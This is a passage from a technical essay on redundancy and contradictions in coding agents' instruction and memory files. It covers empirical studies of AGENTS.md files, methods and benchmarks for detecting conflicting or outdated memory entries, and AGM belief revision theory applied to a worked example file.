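These tests are better evidence against adding requirements than against repeating one, because every rule they added was a new requirement and a second copy of E1 is not. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes an important part of the decline to tension and conflict among the instructions, which an exact duplicate doesn't add. The tests also differ from a real file, where many entries have no bearing on the task at hand.

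### Two studies of AGENTS.md files

Two 2026 studies that compared coding agents with and without an instruction file seem to disagree. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects. With the file, the median running time fell 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) fell 16.6%.

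*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Files generated by a language model raised the average cost by 20% on the first group and 23% on the second, without significantly changing the share of tasks solved. Developers' own files raised costs by up to 19% and the success rate by 2.4% on average, a gain that could easily be chance.

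The studies mostly measured different things. Lulla and colleagues checked in a sample of 50 tasks that the agent had made a serious attempt, but didn't otherwise assess whether the code was correct. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't report running time. An agent can finish sooner and still cost as much or more, because the file adds text for the model to read. In Lulla and colleagues' data, the median total of tokens read and written rose by 1.3%.

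Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents took more steps when given a file, and that GPT-5.2 wrote about 20% more reasoning tokens with files written by developers. Lulla and colleagues found that a closely related model produced less output with a file. The choice of tasks and files may explain the disagreement, since Lulla's team used only changes of at most 100 lines and only files that described the project's architecture and conventions.

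Another explanation, which Khatri (2026) suggests in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, is that one study used Codex and the other used Claude. But Gloaguen's team tested Codex too. Khatri's experiment, with 288 runs on 17 tasks, found no effect on correctness for either agent, though it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

In that experiment, one project's AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, much as E3 does in the example file. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and took about 23% less time. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Codex showed no such reduction. Still, the warning is probably not redundant, because an agent would otherwise learn how long the suite takes by waiting for it to finish.

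Neither of the two larger studies measured the effect of redundancy by comparing a bloated file with a trimmed version of the same file written by developers. Gloaguen and colleagues came closest. They found that a file's length had no significant effect on their results, and that removing whole categories of content from generated files didn't change them either. They also found that agents generally follow the instructions they get. When a file mentioned the Python tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, against fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. A needless instruction therefore probably raises the cost of a task more than it reduces correctness, because the agent does the extra work it is told to do.

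### Turning instructions into checks, and deleting the rest

The consultancy Thoughtworks advises caution about long, stale and contradictory instruction files. In its November update, Thoughtworks' *Agent instruction bloat* (2026) recommends first converting instructions into automatic checks where possible. In the example project, a *hook* (a script that runs at a fixed point in the work) could run the full test suite before each commit and block the commit if a test fails. E1 and E2 could then be deleted, provided the hook also handles the exception in E6.

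Checks enforce rules more dependably than text does. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites 88.3% compliance when a tool called ContextCov turned AGENTS.md rules into checks outside the model, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. A short line in the file may still be worth keeping if it saves the agent from failing the check first. Preferences such as "explain changes simply" are hard to check automatically and have to stay as text.

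Thoughtworks then advises retesting the remaining instructions against each new model and deleting those it no longer needs. Its example is Anthropic, which removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the company supplies, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic measured no loss on its coding evaluations. The evaluations covered the shortened prompt as a whole, so the result avoids the problem of single removals. But not all of the removed text was redundant. Anthropic moved its guidance on code review and verification into separate files that the model opens when needed, and replaced a strict rule against comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The evaluations also wouldn't have shown a loss from deleting an instruction whose effect they don't measure.

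Smaller teams rarely have such evaluations, and they may not know which lines were written for an older model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that when the instructions built into coding agents have no recorded rationale, a maintainer may struggle to tell a lasting requirement from a workaround for a model no longer in use.

Keeping a redundant entry out is easier than finding it later. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from users' corrections and adds one only if no existing rule covers the requirement. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) advises maintainers not to add a rule for every agent failure, and to check first whether the instructions contributed to it. For instance, if the agent skipped the tests even though E1 was already in the file, the ten-minute limit in E4 might be the cause, and adding E2 would leave that limit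 in place.

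## When entries contradict each other or the world

Facts contradict each other when they cannot all be true. Instructions contradict each other when the agent could face a situation in which it cannot follow all of them. A *conflict set* is a set of entries that contradict each other but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed.

In the example file, E1, E3 and E4 form a conflict set. Adding E5 does not make a larger conflict set, because removing E5 would not resolve the conflict. The set mixes facts with instructions, since the instructions E1 and E4 conflict only because of the fact in E3. The definition has to assume that the agent carries out its task, because otherwise the agent could avoid breaking either instruction by never committing anything.

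### Direct, conditional and three-way conflicts

The entries "Install packages with npm" and "Never install packages with npm" contradict each other, so the agent breaks one of them whenever it installs a package.

E1 and E6 conflict only when a commit changes nothing but documentation, because E1 requires running the full test suite and E6 requires skipping it. When a commit changes code, E6 doesn't apply, so the agent can obey both. The word "every" in E1 rules out exceptions, though most people would read E6 as one and see no problem.

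E1, E3 and E4 conflict only as a group, because any two of them are compatible:

- With E1 and E3, every commit is slow, but the agent can still run the tests.
- With E1 and E4, the agent can do both if the test suite is fast.
- With E3 and E4, the agent can commit in time if it doesn't have to run the suite.

E2 repeats E1, so E2, E3 and E4 form another conflict set. Deleting E1 would therefore not help unless someone deleted E2 as well.

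### Conflict with the world

The entries in a memory store can agree with each other and still be wrong, or conflict only because one of them is out of date. Suppose a developer speeds up the test suite to eight minutes. E3 is now stale, though nobody has edited the file, and an agent could run the tests and commit within ten minutes. A judge that read only the file would still report a conflict between E1, E3 and E4, and might recommend deleting E1 or E4 when it is E3 that needs correcting.

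An agent can test E3 by timing the suite, much as GitHub Copilot checks a stored fact against the current code. E5 contains nothing to test and doesn't mention the broken logger that prompted it, so the agent may keep following E5 even though the surrounding code uses the logger.

### Same subject, same attribute, different value

Databases offer a more exact definition for facts. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, treats a fact as a subject, an attribute, a value and a period during which the value holds. Write two facts as (*s*₁, *p*₁, *v*₁) and (*s*₂, *p*₂, *v*₂), where the first holds from *a*₁ up to but not including *b*₁, and the second from *a*₂ up to but not including *b*₂. They contradict each other if:

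- *s*₁ = *s*₂ and *p*₁ = *p*₂ (same subject and attribute),
- *v*₁ ≠ *v*₂ (different value), and
- max(*a*₁, *a*₂) < min(*b*₁, *b*₂) (the periods overlap).

In Wang's example, one record lists Alice's medication as penicillin from March, and a later record lists it as amoxicillin for an overlapping period. The two records contradict each other, but they would not if the penicillin record had ended on the day the amoxicillin record began. A record's subject and attribute together are its *key*. A program needs to compare only records with the same key, which is fast even in a large store.

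The definition works only for attributes that have one value at a time. Alice, for example, might be taking both drugs. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) found that only 900 of 5,839 keys in Wikidata, a public database of facts, had a single value in every year, though some of the others may have had one value at a time that changed partway through a year.

Contradictions are harder to detect in free text. Entries in an instruction file usually have no dates, so "The full suite takes 40 minutes" and "The full suite takes 12 minutes" both appear to hold indefinitely. An instruction such as E6 has a condition and an action instead of a value. E3 is about the test suite and E4 is about commits, so they share no key, and comparing values would not connect them.

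When a language model chooses the key names, it can give even the same plain fact different keys, such as "lives_in" and "home_city". In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) had a model extract facts from a text with 239 distinct keys, and the model produced 346. To fix this, their system looks for keys with similar names and has a model judge whether they mean the same thing.

Murshed measured the effect of such mismatches using 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The systems tested replaced an old statement when they matched a new one to the same fact. The table shows how often the top search result was the current value.

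| How the system recognised the same fact | Full names throughout | Short names after the first mention |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar embedding | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Similar spelling, given a list of full names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Perfect recognition | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Short names such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard" also make searching harder, so the last row falls too. But most of the loss in the first row comes from failing to link two statements about the same person. Matching names by spelling recovers much of that loss without a language model. Murshed shortened the names mechanically, so pronouns and nicknames in real notes would probably cause more errors.

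### Inference models and judges

Natural-language inference can find contradictions without keys. A model takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. It could detect that "Always use pnpm" contradicts "Install packages with npm" if it has learned that both are package managers. These models learn mostly from sentences that describe situations, so they may be less reliable on instructions. A model that takes two sentences at a time also can't find a conflict like the one between E1, E3 and E4. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) makes the same point about contradictions that depend on three documents.

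A judge is more flexible, because it can read the whole file and use background knowledge. It also needs more labels than "conflict" and "no conflict". *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label a new statement's relation to each older entry as duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible over time, or unrelated. Fixed rules about attributes and dates then correct the labels, and only an update or a contradiction can directly invalidate an old entry. The test cases include entries that resemble an outdated one but are still valid. But each case has only six old entries, so the tests reveal little about larger stores.

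Rules alone can catch some conflicts. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a shared memory in which a program checks for clashes, such as two activities planned for the same time, and calls a language model only when its rules cannot decide.

Judges can miss conflicts that nobody states outright. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations such as one in which a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. LightMem, one of the systems tested, looks up the three most similar old entries when a new statement arrives. These included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but the language model, GPT-4o-mini, marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, so a current model would probably detect more.

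### Why most alarms can be false

Checking every combination of entries gives a judge many chances to be wrong. A file of 39 entries, the median size Chakrabarti found, has 741 pairs and 9,139 groups of three.

Suppose that five of the 741 pairs really conflict. Suppose also that the judge flags 90% of conflicting pairs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of compatible pairs (its specificity). These rates are illustrative, not measured. The judge would then produce:

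- 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 correct alarms, and
- 0.05 × 736 = 36.8 false alarms.

About nine in ten alarms would be false, even though the judge is right about nearly every pair. Its specificity would have to be about 99.4% for half of the alarms to be correct. The share of false alarms would be even higher for groups of three. If one group out of 9,139 really conflicted, the same judge would raise about 457 false alarms.

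The model that dos Santos and colleagues used to look for conflicting instructions did better than this, since 57% of the files it flagged contained a conflict. But it judged whole files, and a file is much more likely to contain a conflict than a random pair of its entries is.

If the judge's errors were independent, asking it again about each flagged pair would leave about 4 real conflicts and 2 false alarms. In practice, the same model will often repeat its mistakes. Checking each entry when the agent adds it spreads the work out. A fortieth entry creates only 39 new pairs, or about two false alarms, but it also creates 741 new groups of three entries.

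Another option is to compare a new entry only with the most similar old ones. ERASE, a method that Murshed rebuilt from its published description, retrieves the five nearest entries and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each. This reduces false alarms but misses any conflict between entries that look different, such as E3 and E4, which share only the word "minutes". In Murshed's tests with short names, the outdated entry often wasn't among the five, so the model never checked it.

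Reviewing 37 false alarms takes a person some time, but a system that acts on them automatically loses valid entries. When Qwen2.5-14B made the decisions for ERASE, it deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the test facts, the search results no longer contained any version, current or outdated. With GLM-4.6, a stronger model, the results were much better, and the current value ranked first for 95.3% of facts when statements used full names.

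### What an outdated rival does to an answer

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) describes FactConsolidation, a part of the benchmark MemoryAgentBench that tests whether an agent uses the new version of a fact when it sees both the old and the new in its store. A model reads a long list of numbered statements in which an altered version often follows a true fact, and its instructions are to trust the statement with the higher number.

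Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, took 74 questions from this test and gave each model just four statements per question. In one condition, these were the newest version of the fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated version replaced one of the unrelated statements. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. The models gave the outdated answer in all 50 new errors. The amount of text was about the same in both conditions, so the outdated statement itself must have caused the errors.

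The effect may not be the same size in ordinary notes. The newer statements were invented, while the older ones often matched common knowledge, so the models' training often supported the outdated answer. For example, one pair stated that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and later that Thomas Kyd did. The study also used only two small models from the same family.

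*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found a smaller effect from keeping a conclusion after someone corrected the fact it was drawn from, as would happen if someone corrected E3 but left E7 in place. Accuracy was 90.7% with the old conclusion in memory and 99.6% after it was removed. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so here too the extra text did little harm by itself.

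Showing dates greatly helps models choose the current version of a fact. Murshed compared two systems that ranked the same statement first for each of 468 questions, and that statement gave the current value 98.9% of the time. One system's other four results included outdated versions of the fact, while the other system had already removed those. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the first system and 98.3% with the second, a gap of 65.6 points. For GLM-4.6, the gap was 29.5 points. When the prompt showed the year of each statement, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3% with both systems, and the gap for GLM-4.6 fell to 1.5 points.

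Without dates, the model had no sound way to tell which version was current, so its low scores are not really failures of reasoning. An agent reading most instruction files is in the same position. Adding a date to each entry would be an easy improvement, provided the dates are right.

### Newer scores on FactConsolidation

Scores on this test have risen since 2025. *Single-hop* questions need one fact. *Multi-hop* questions, such as where a person's spouse died, need several, any of which may have changed. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) has a model list the relevant statements in a fixed format, then applies the rule for choosing among them in a separate step. Qin and Lu's system keeps one current value for each key and lets the model look things up several times. The table gives results for the longest version of the test, which has 262,000 tokens.

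| Source | Method | Model | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | As much of the history as fits in the prompt | GPT-4o | 60% | 5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Whole history in the prompt | GPT-5-mini | 78% | 28% |
| *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* | List the statements, then apply the rule | GPT-4o | 93% | 41% |
| Qin and Lu | Every version, numbered by order of arrival | Qwen3-4B | 90% | 8% |
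| Qin and Lu | One current value per key, several lookups | Qwen3-4B | 87% | 29% |

According to figures collected in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026), GPT-4o's single-hop score is 92% on a history of 6,000 tokens and 85% on one of 64,000. The score drops to 60% on the longest history, partly because the test discarded the oldest half of that history to fit GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens.

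Single-hop questions can now mostly be answered by keeping track of updates. *StateFuse* (2026) found that keeping the latest value for each key answered 97.5% of 282 questions about conflicting facts. This works because every statement in the test is reliably numbered and later statements always supersede earlier ones. Entries in a real file often have no number, and a later entry may be a mistake.

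Contradictions explain only part of the low multi-hop scores. Qin and Lu's small model also had trouble connecting several facts when no outdated versions interfered. Given a store with perfectly matched keys, it still answered only 31 to 39% of the multi-hop questions on the shortest history in a single reading.

### Failing to find the newer entry and failing to use it

An agent can give an outdated answer because its search didn't return the newer entry, or because it had both entries in its context window and relied on the old one. Better search can fix only the first problem. An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md loads in full unless it exceeds a size limit, so an agent that follows an outdated line in a fully loaded file had the newer line in context and failed to use it.

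Poikarayil and colleagues separated search errors from the model's own errors by checking what the search had returned. It had returned the newest statement for all 100 questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B answered only 45% correctly when it read about four statements per question. Retrieving more text, the usual remedy for a poor search, lowered this to 32% when the model read about 34 statements.

In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems for both kinds of failure. They simulated conversations with 12 users, each about 204,000 tokens long, and included three kinds of conflict. In a *dynamic* conflict, something about the user really changes. In a *static* conflict, a later statement wrongly contradicts a fact that cannot change, such as a birthplace. In a *conditional* conflict, two preferences each hold in different circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and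 milk in the evening. The table shows how often each system answered correctly.

| Memory system | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |

*EMIR²* (2026), published four months later, still lists the same scores for these six systems. LangMem was best at following real changes and among the worst at the other two kinds. A system would produce this pattern if it always preferred the newest statement, which works for a new address but not for a second birthplace. The static scores may be somewhat harsh, because a system can detect that one of two birthplaces must be wrong but may have no way to determine which. Asking the user could be better than guessing.

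In most systems, wrong answers occurred mainly because the search didn't return the right memory. LangMem was an exception on dynamic conflicts. The right memory was among its top three results for 78% of those questions, but it answered only 50% correctly.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the system noticed a conflict. No system recognised more than about 25% of the static contradictions when asked about them, and Memobase, which answered 42% of the static questions correctly, recognised only 7%. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for testing answers without inspecting the memory store, so a system can pass even when its store is wrong. The contradiction then stays in the store, and the system may answer the next question incorrectly.

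### Conflicts that nobody states

In all the tests described so far, the new statement explicitly gives a different value or condition. Chao and colleagues built STALE for *implicit conflicts*, in which a new statement makes an old one obsolete without mentioning it. In some of its 400 scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute, as with the apartment in Portland. In the others, a change in one attribute makes a statement about another obsolete. For example, if a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, the assistant should stop assuming that they cycle.

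Each scenario comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week, that requires the new information without mentioning it. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same attribute and the second for changes that affect a different one.

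| System | Direct question | Outdated assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

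Gemini 3.1 Pro usually knew that a fact was outdated when asked, but it often went along with a user who assumed it was still true. LightMem's search returned the new information for 77.5% of the questions with an outdated assumption, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. Some scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, though a cautious assistant might reasonably ask first.

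Chao and colleagues designed their own system, CUPMem, which looks for affected entries when new information arrives. If the user moves, for instance, it also rechecks what it has stored about their commute. A language model then determines whether each entry still holds, and the system keeps outdated ones from being used as assumptions in later answers. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it still handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests correctly.

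*TRACE* (2026) later tested CUPMem with a Qwen model on a small set of the harder scenarios, in which one change undermines a different fact. CUPMem scored 81.7% in one group of 20. Processing used a lot of tokens, between 1.92 and 2.13 million across the groups, and most stored entries may never come up in a question. The same kind of check on a 39-line instruction file would involve far less text, but it would also require information about which lines depend on which, and files like the example don't record that.

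## Belief revision theory and its operators

After finding a conflict, an agent still has to decide which entry to remove. Belief revision theory, a branch of logic, studies how to give up and add beliefs rationally.

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) set out the standard model of belief revision, called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, while Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences. The model therefore has roots in the revision of rules as well as beliefs.

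### Belief sets and three kinds of change

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Formally, *K* is a belief set when *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*K*) is the set of all logical consequences of *K*. A belief set that contains "The full suite takes 40 minutes" also contains "The full suite takes 40 minutes or the logger is broken" and infinitely many other sentences. No one actually believes all of these, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as everything a person is committed to believing.

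A belief set can change in three ways:

- *Expansion*, *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and removes nothing. The result is Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}), which may be inconsistent.
- *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *p*, removes enough that *p* no longer follows. It doesn't assert the opposite of *p*.
- *Revision*, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever must go to keep the whole consistent.

An agent that only appends lines to its memory file performs expansions. The *Levi identity* builds revision out of the other two operations:

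*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Here ¬*p* means "not *p*". To accept that the test suite takes eight minutes, an agent first gives up E3, so that its remaining beliefs no longer imply "The suite doesn't take eight minutes". It then adds the new figure.

### The basic postulates

Logic alone rarely determines what a contraction should remove. If two beliefs together imply *p*, giving up either one is enough. AGM therefore doesn't prescribe a single result. It states conditions, called *postulates*, that every rational operation should satisfy. The six basic postulates for contraction are:

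| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ÷ *p* = Cn(*K* ÷ *p*) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | If *p* ∉ Cn(∅), then *p* ∉ *K* ÷ *p* | *p* is gone, unless it is a truth of logic |
| Inclusion | *K* ÷ *p* ⊆ *K* | Nothing new appears |
| Vacuity | If *p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ÷ *p* = *K* | Removing a sentence that isn't there changes nothing |
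| Extensionality | If *p* ↔ *q* ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* ÷ *p* = *K* ÷ *q* | Removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result |
| Recovery | *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p* | Removing *p* and adding it back restores every original belief |

The six for revision are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* \* *p* = Cn(*K* \* *p*) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
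| Success | *p* ∈ *K* \* *p* | The new sentence is in the result |
| Inclusion | *K* \* *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | Revision adds nothing that expansion wouldn't add |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* \* *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* contradicts nothing, nothing has to go |
| Consistency | If *p* is consistent, so is *K* \* *p* | The result contains no contradiction, unless *p* itself does |
| Extensionality | If *p* ↔ *q* ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* \* *p* = *K* \* *q* | Logically equivalent news has the same result |

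Success is the most controversial postulate for revision, because it makes the agent accept whatever arrives. Later models let an agent refuse new information.

The six basic revision postulates do not guarantee that a system preserves unrelated entries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an operation satisfies all six even if it discards every old belief whenever the new sentence contradicts any of them. For example, an agent could satisfy them even if it erased the rest of its memory when correcting the recorded running time of its tests.

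Two supplementary postulates cover news that comes in two parts. Superexpansion is the condition that *K* \* (*p* ∧ *q*) ⊆ (*K* \* *p*) + *q*, where ∧ means "and". Subexpansion is the reverse inclusion, which applies when *K* \* *p* doesn't rule out *q*. In those cases, learning both parts at once has the same result as revising by *p* and then simply adding *q*.

### Partial meet contraction

Alchourrón and colleagues also gave a procedure for removing a sentence *p* from *K*. It begins with the *remainders*, which are the subsets of *K* that don't imply *p* but would if any other sentence from *K* were added. In *partial meet contraction*, a *selection function* picks the best remainders, and the contraction keeps only the sentences they all share. Picking a single remainder is *maxichoice* contraction, and picking all of them is *full meet* contraction.

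A representation theorem shows that the operations on a belief set that satisfy the six basic postulates for contraction are exactly those that some selection function produces.

The criterion for preferring one remainder to another has to come from outside logic. It is often an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by which to give up last. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) object that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users or data. They add that exact revision is co-NP-complete in general, so the known methods become impractically slow on some large inputs. For an instruction file of a few dozen lines, missing preferences are probably a more serious problem than slow revision.

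### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed postulate in the theory. It seems right when someone stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where it seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

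The reason lies in the sentences that a belief set contains automatically. Suppose that *K* contains *p* and *q*. It then also contains "if *p*, then *q*", which follows from *q*. This conditional survives every partial meet contraction by *p*:

1. Suppose that some remainder lacked the conditional. By the definition of a remainder, adding the conditional would make *p* follow.
2. The remainder would therefore already imply "if (if *p*, then *q*), then *p*".
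3. In classical logic that sentence is equivalent to *p*, so the remainder would imply *p*, which no remainder does.

When *p* is added back, *q* returns too, because it follows from *p* and the surviving conditional. In the example, the reader was never told that "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", but believes it throughout.

Recovery can have even stranger consequences. Suppose someone believes George is a mass murderer, gives up the belief that he is a criminal, and then learns that George is a shoplifter. Being a shoplifter implies being a criminal, so under Recovery the belief that George is a mass murderer comes back.

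Almeida and Casals report that no weaker substitute for Recovery has gained wide acceptance. *Core-retainment* requires only that every lost belief contributed in some way to implying *p*, but for belief sets, any contraction that satisfies it also satisfies Recovery. Severe withdrawal does not satisfy Recovery, but it links unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other.

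### Belief bases

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a version of the theory for *belief bases*, which are finite lists of the statements written down, without everything that follows from them. Derived beliefs are held only as long as the base supports them. A memory file resembles a belief base much more closely than a belief set.

Recovery can fail for belief bases without any special mechanism. Suppose a base contains "The coin was tossed" and "The coin landed heads". The second statement implies the first, so removing the belief in the toss means removing both. Adding the toss back restores only the toss, because the base has not kept the conditional "If the coin was tossed, it landed heads".

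A belief base can also represent a file that contains a conflict. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence. Inconsistent bases, however, can differ. *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* (Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of {*p*, ¬*p*, *q*} and {*p*, ¬*p*, ¬*q*}. Removing *p* leaves {¬*p*, *q*} and {¬*p*, ¬*q*}, which still disagree about *q*. An agent can therefore add a conflicting entry first and remove the conflict afterwards, which logicians call *external revision*. *Internal revision* follows the order of the Levi identity and removes whatever conflicts with the new entry before adding it.

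Hansson used two postulates to prevent needless losses, each requiring a reason for every removal. Suppose the entry *q* was in the base *A* and contraction by *p* removed it.

- **Relevance:** there is a set *A*′ with *A* ÷ *p* ⊆ *A*′ ⊆ *A* that doesn't imply *p*, but *A*′ ∪ {*q*} does.
- **Core-retainment:** there is a set *A*′ ⊆ *A* that doesn't imply *p*, but *A*′ ∪ {*q*} does.

Relevance is stricter because *A*′ must include everything the contraction kept. It allows *q* to be removed only if *q* could still help to imply *p* given what remains, whereas core-retainment requires only that *q* helped some part of the original base to imply *p*.

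An operation on a belief base is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies success, inclusion, relevance and *uniformity*. Uniformity requires that contracting by either of two sentences give the same result if the same subsets of the base imply both. Replacing relevance with core-retainment gives *kernel contraction*. *Multiple Kernel Contraction* (Fermé, Saez and Sanz, 2003) restates Hansson's definition. A *p-kernel* is a subset of the base that implies *p* and has no smaller subset that does so. An *incision function* selects at least one entry from each kernel, and the contraction removes the selected entries. Every partial meet contraction of a base is also a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions.

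### Resolving the conflict between E1, E2, E3 and E4

Removing a contradiction from a base works like removing any other sentence. The kernels are then the conflict sets, and the remainders are the maximal consistent subsets of the base.

Take a commit that changes code, so that E6 doesn't apply. Since the theory deals with statements, read E1 and E2 as "The agent runs the full suite before this commit" and E4 as "The agent finishes this commit within ten minutes". Assume also that every test belongs to the suite and that the test run counts towards the ten minutes. The conflict sets are {E1, E3, E4} and {E2, E3, E4}, and there are three remainders:

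| Remainder | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| E1, E2, E4 | The claim that the suite takes 40 minutes |
| E1, E2, E3 | The ten-minute limit |
| E3, E4 | The testing rule, in both wordings |

Partial meet contraction can select any one of these remainders. If it selects two, it keeps only the entries they share, which are E1 and E2, E3 alone, or E4 alone, depending on the pair. Selecting all three, as full meet contraction does, avoids the choice but loses all four entries. There are seven possible results.

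Kernel contraction allows 13 results, because it may remove any set of entries that includes E3, E4, or both E1 and E2. Seven of these are the partial meet results. The other six remove just one of the two testing entries, E1 or E2, together with E3, E4 or both. For example, the agent might remove E1 and E3 and keep E2 and E4. Core-retainment permits this because E1 contributed to a conflict with E3 and E4, but relevance rules it out because, once E3 is gone, adding E1 back to E2 and E4 would cause no conflict.

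Oveisi and colleagues describe a stricter form, *saturated* kernel contraction, which never removes an entry that the remaining entries still imply. Since E1 and E2 imply each other, this requirement rules out all six extra results.

Relevance and this stricter requirement both rule out deleting an entry just to tidy the file. Removing a redundant entry is therefore a separate operation from resolving a conflict, and there is a good reason to do it first. Suppose a program resolves conflicts with as few deletions as possible. If the file contained only E1, E3 and E4, each solution would take one deletion. With E2 added, giving up the testing rule takes two deletions, while giving up the time limit still takes one, so the program will always keep the testing rule just because it appears twice.

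Random choice has the same bias. If a program removes one random entry from {E1, E3, E4}, the testing rule disappears a third of the time. If it picks one random entry from each of the two conflict sets, the rule disappears only when it picks both E1 and E2, which happens one time in nine.

If E4 is a new instruction and the agent performs a revision, the success postulate requires the agent to keep E4, so it can end up with E1, E2 and E4, with E3 and E4, or with E4 alone. Where an agent can test an entry, as it can test E3, testing is better than choosing by any formal preference.

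### One claim per entry

As belief sets, {*p*, *q*} and {*p* ∧ *q*} have the same consequences. As belief bases they behave differently when *p* goes:

- The base {*p*, *q*} has one remainder, {*q*}, so *q* survives.
- The base {*p* ∧ *q*} has only one subset that doesn't imply *p*, the empty set, so *q* disappears with *p*.

Nebel, Wölfl and Hué asked students in a knowledge representation course what happens to each of the same two bases after revision by ¬*p*. In a memory file, the two claims might be "Install packages with pnpm" and "Keep commit messages short". If someone writes them as one entry and the team later returns to npm, deleting the entry also deletes the preference about commit messages. An agent could rewrite the entry to keep the second half, but it would have to separate the claims itself and might drop or alter one.

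This is a strong argument for one claim per entry, but a condition or exception isn't a separate claim. "Run the full suite before every commit unless only documentation changed" is a single rule, and splitting it into E1 and E6 creates a conflict.

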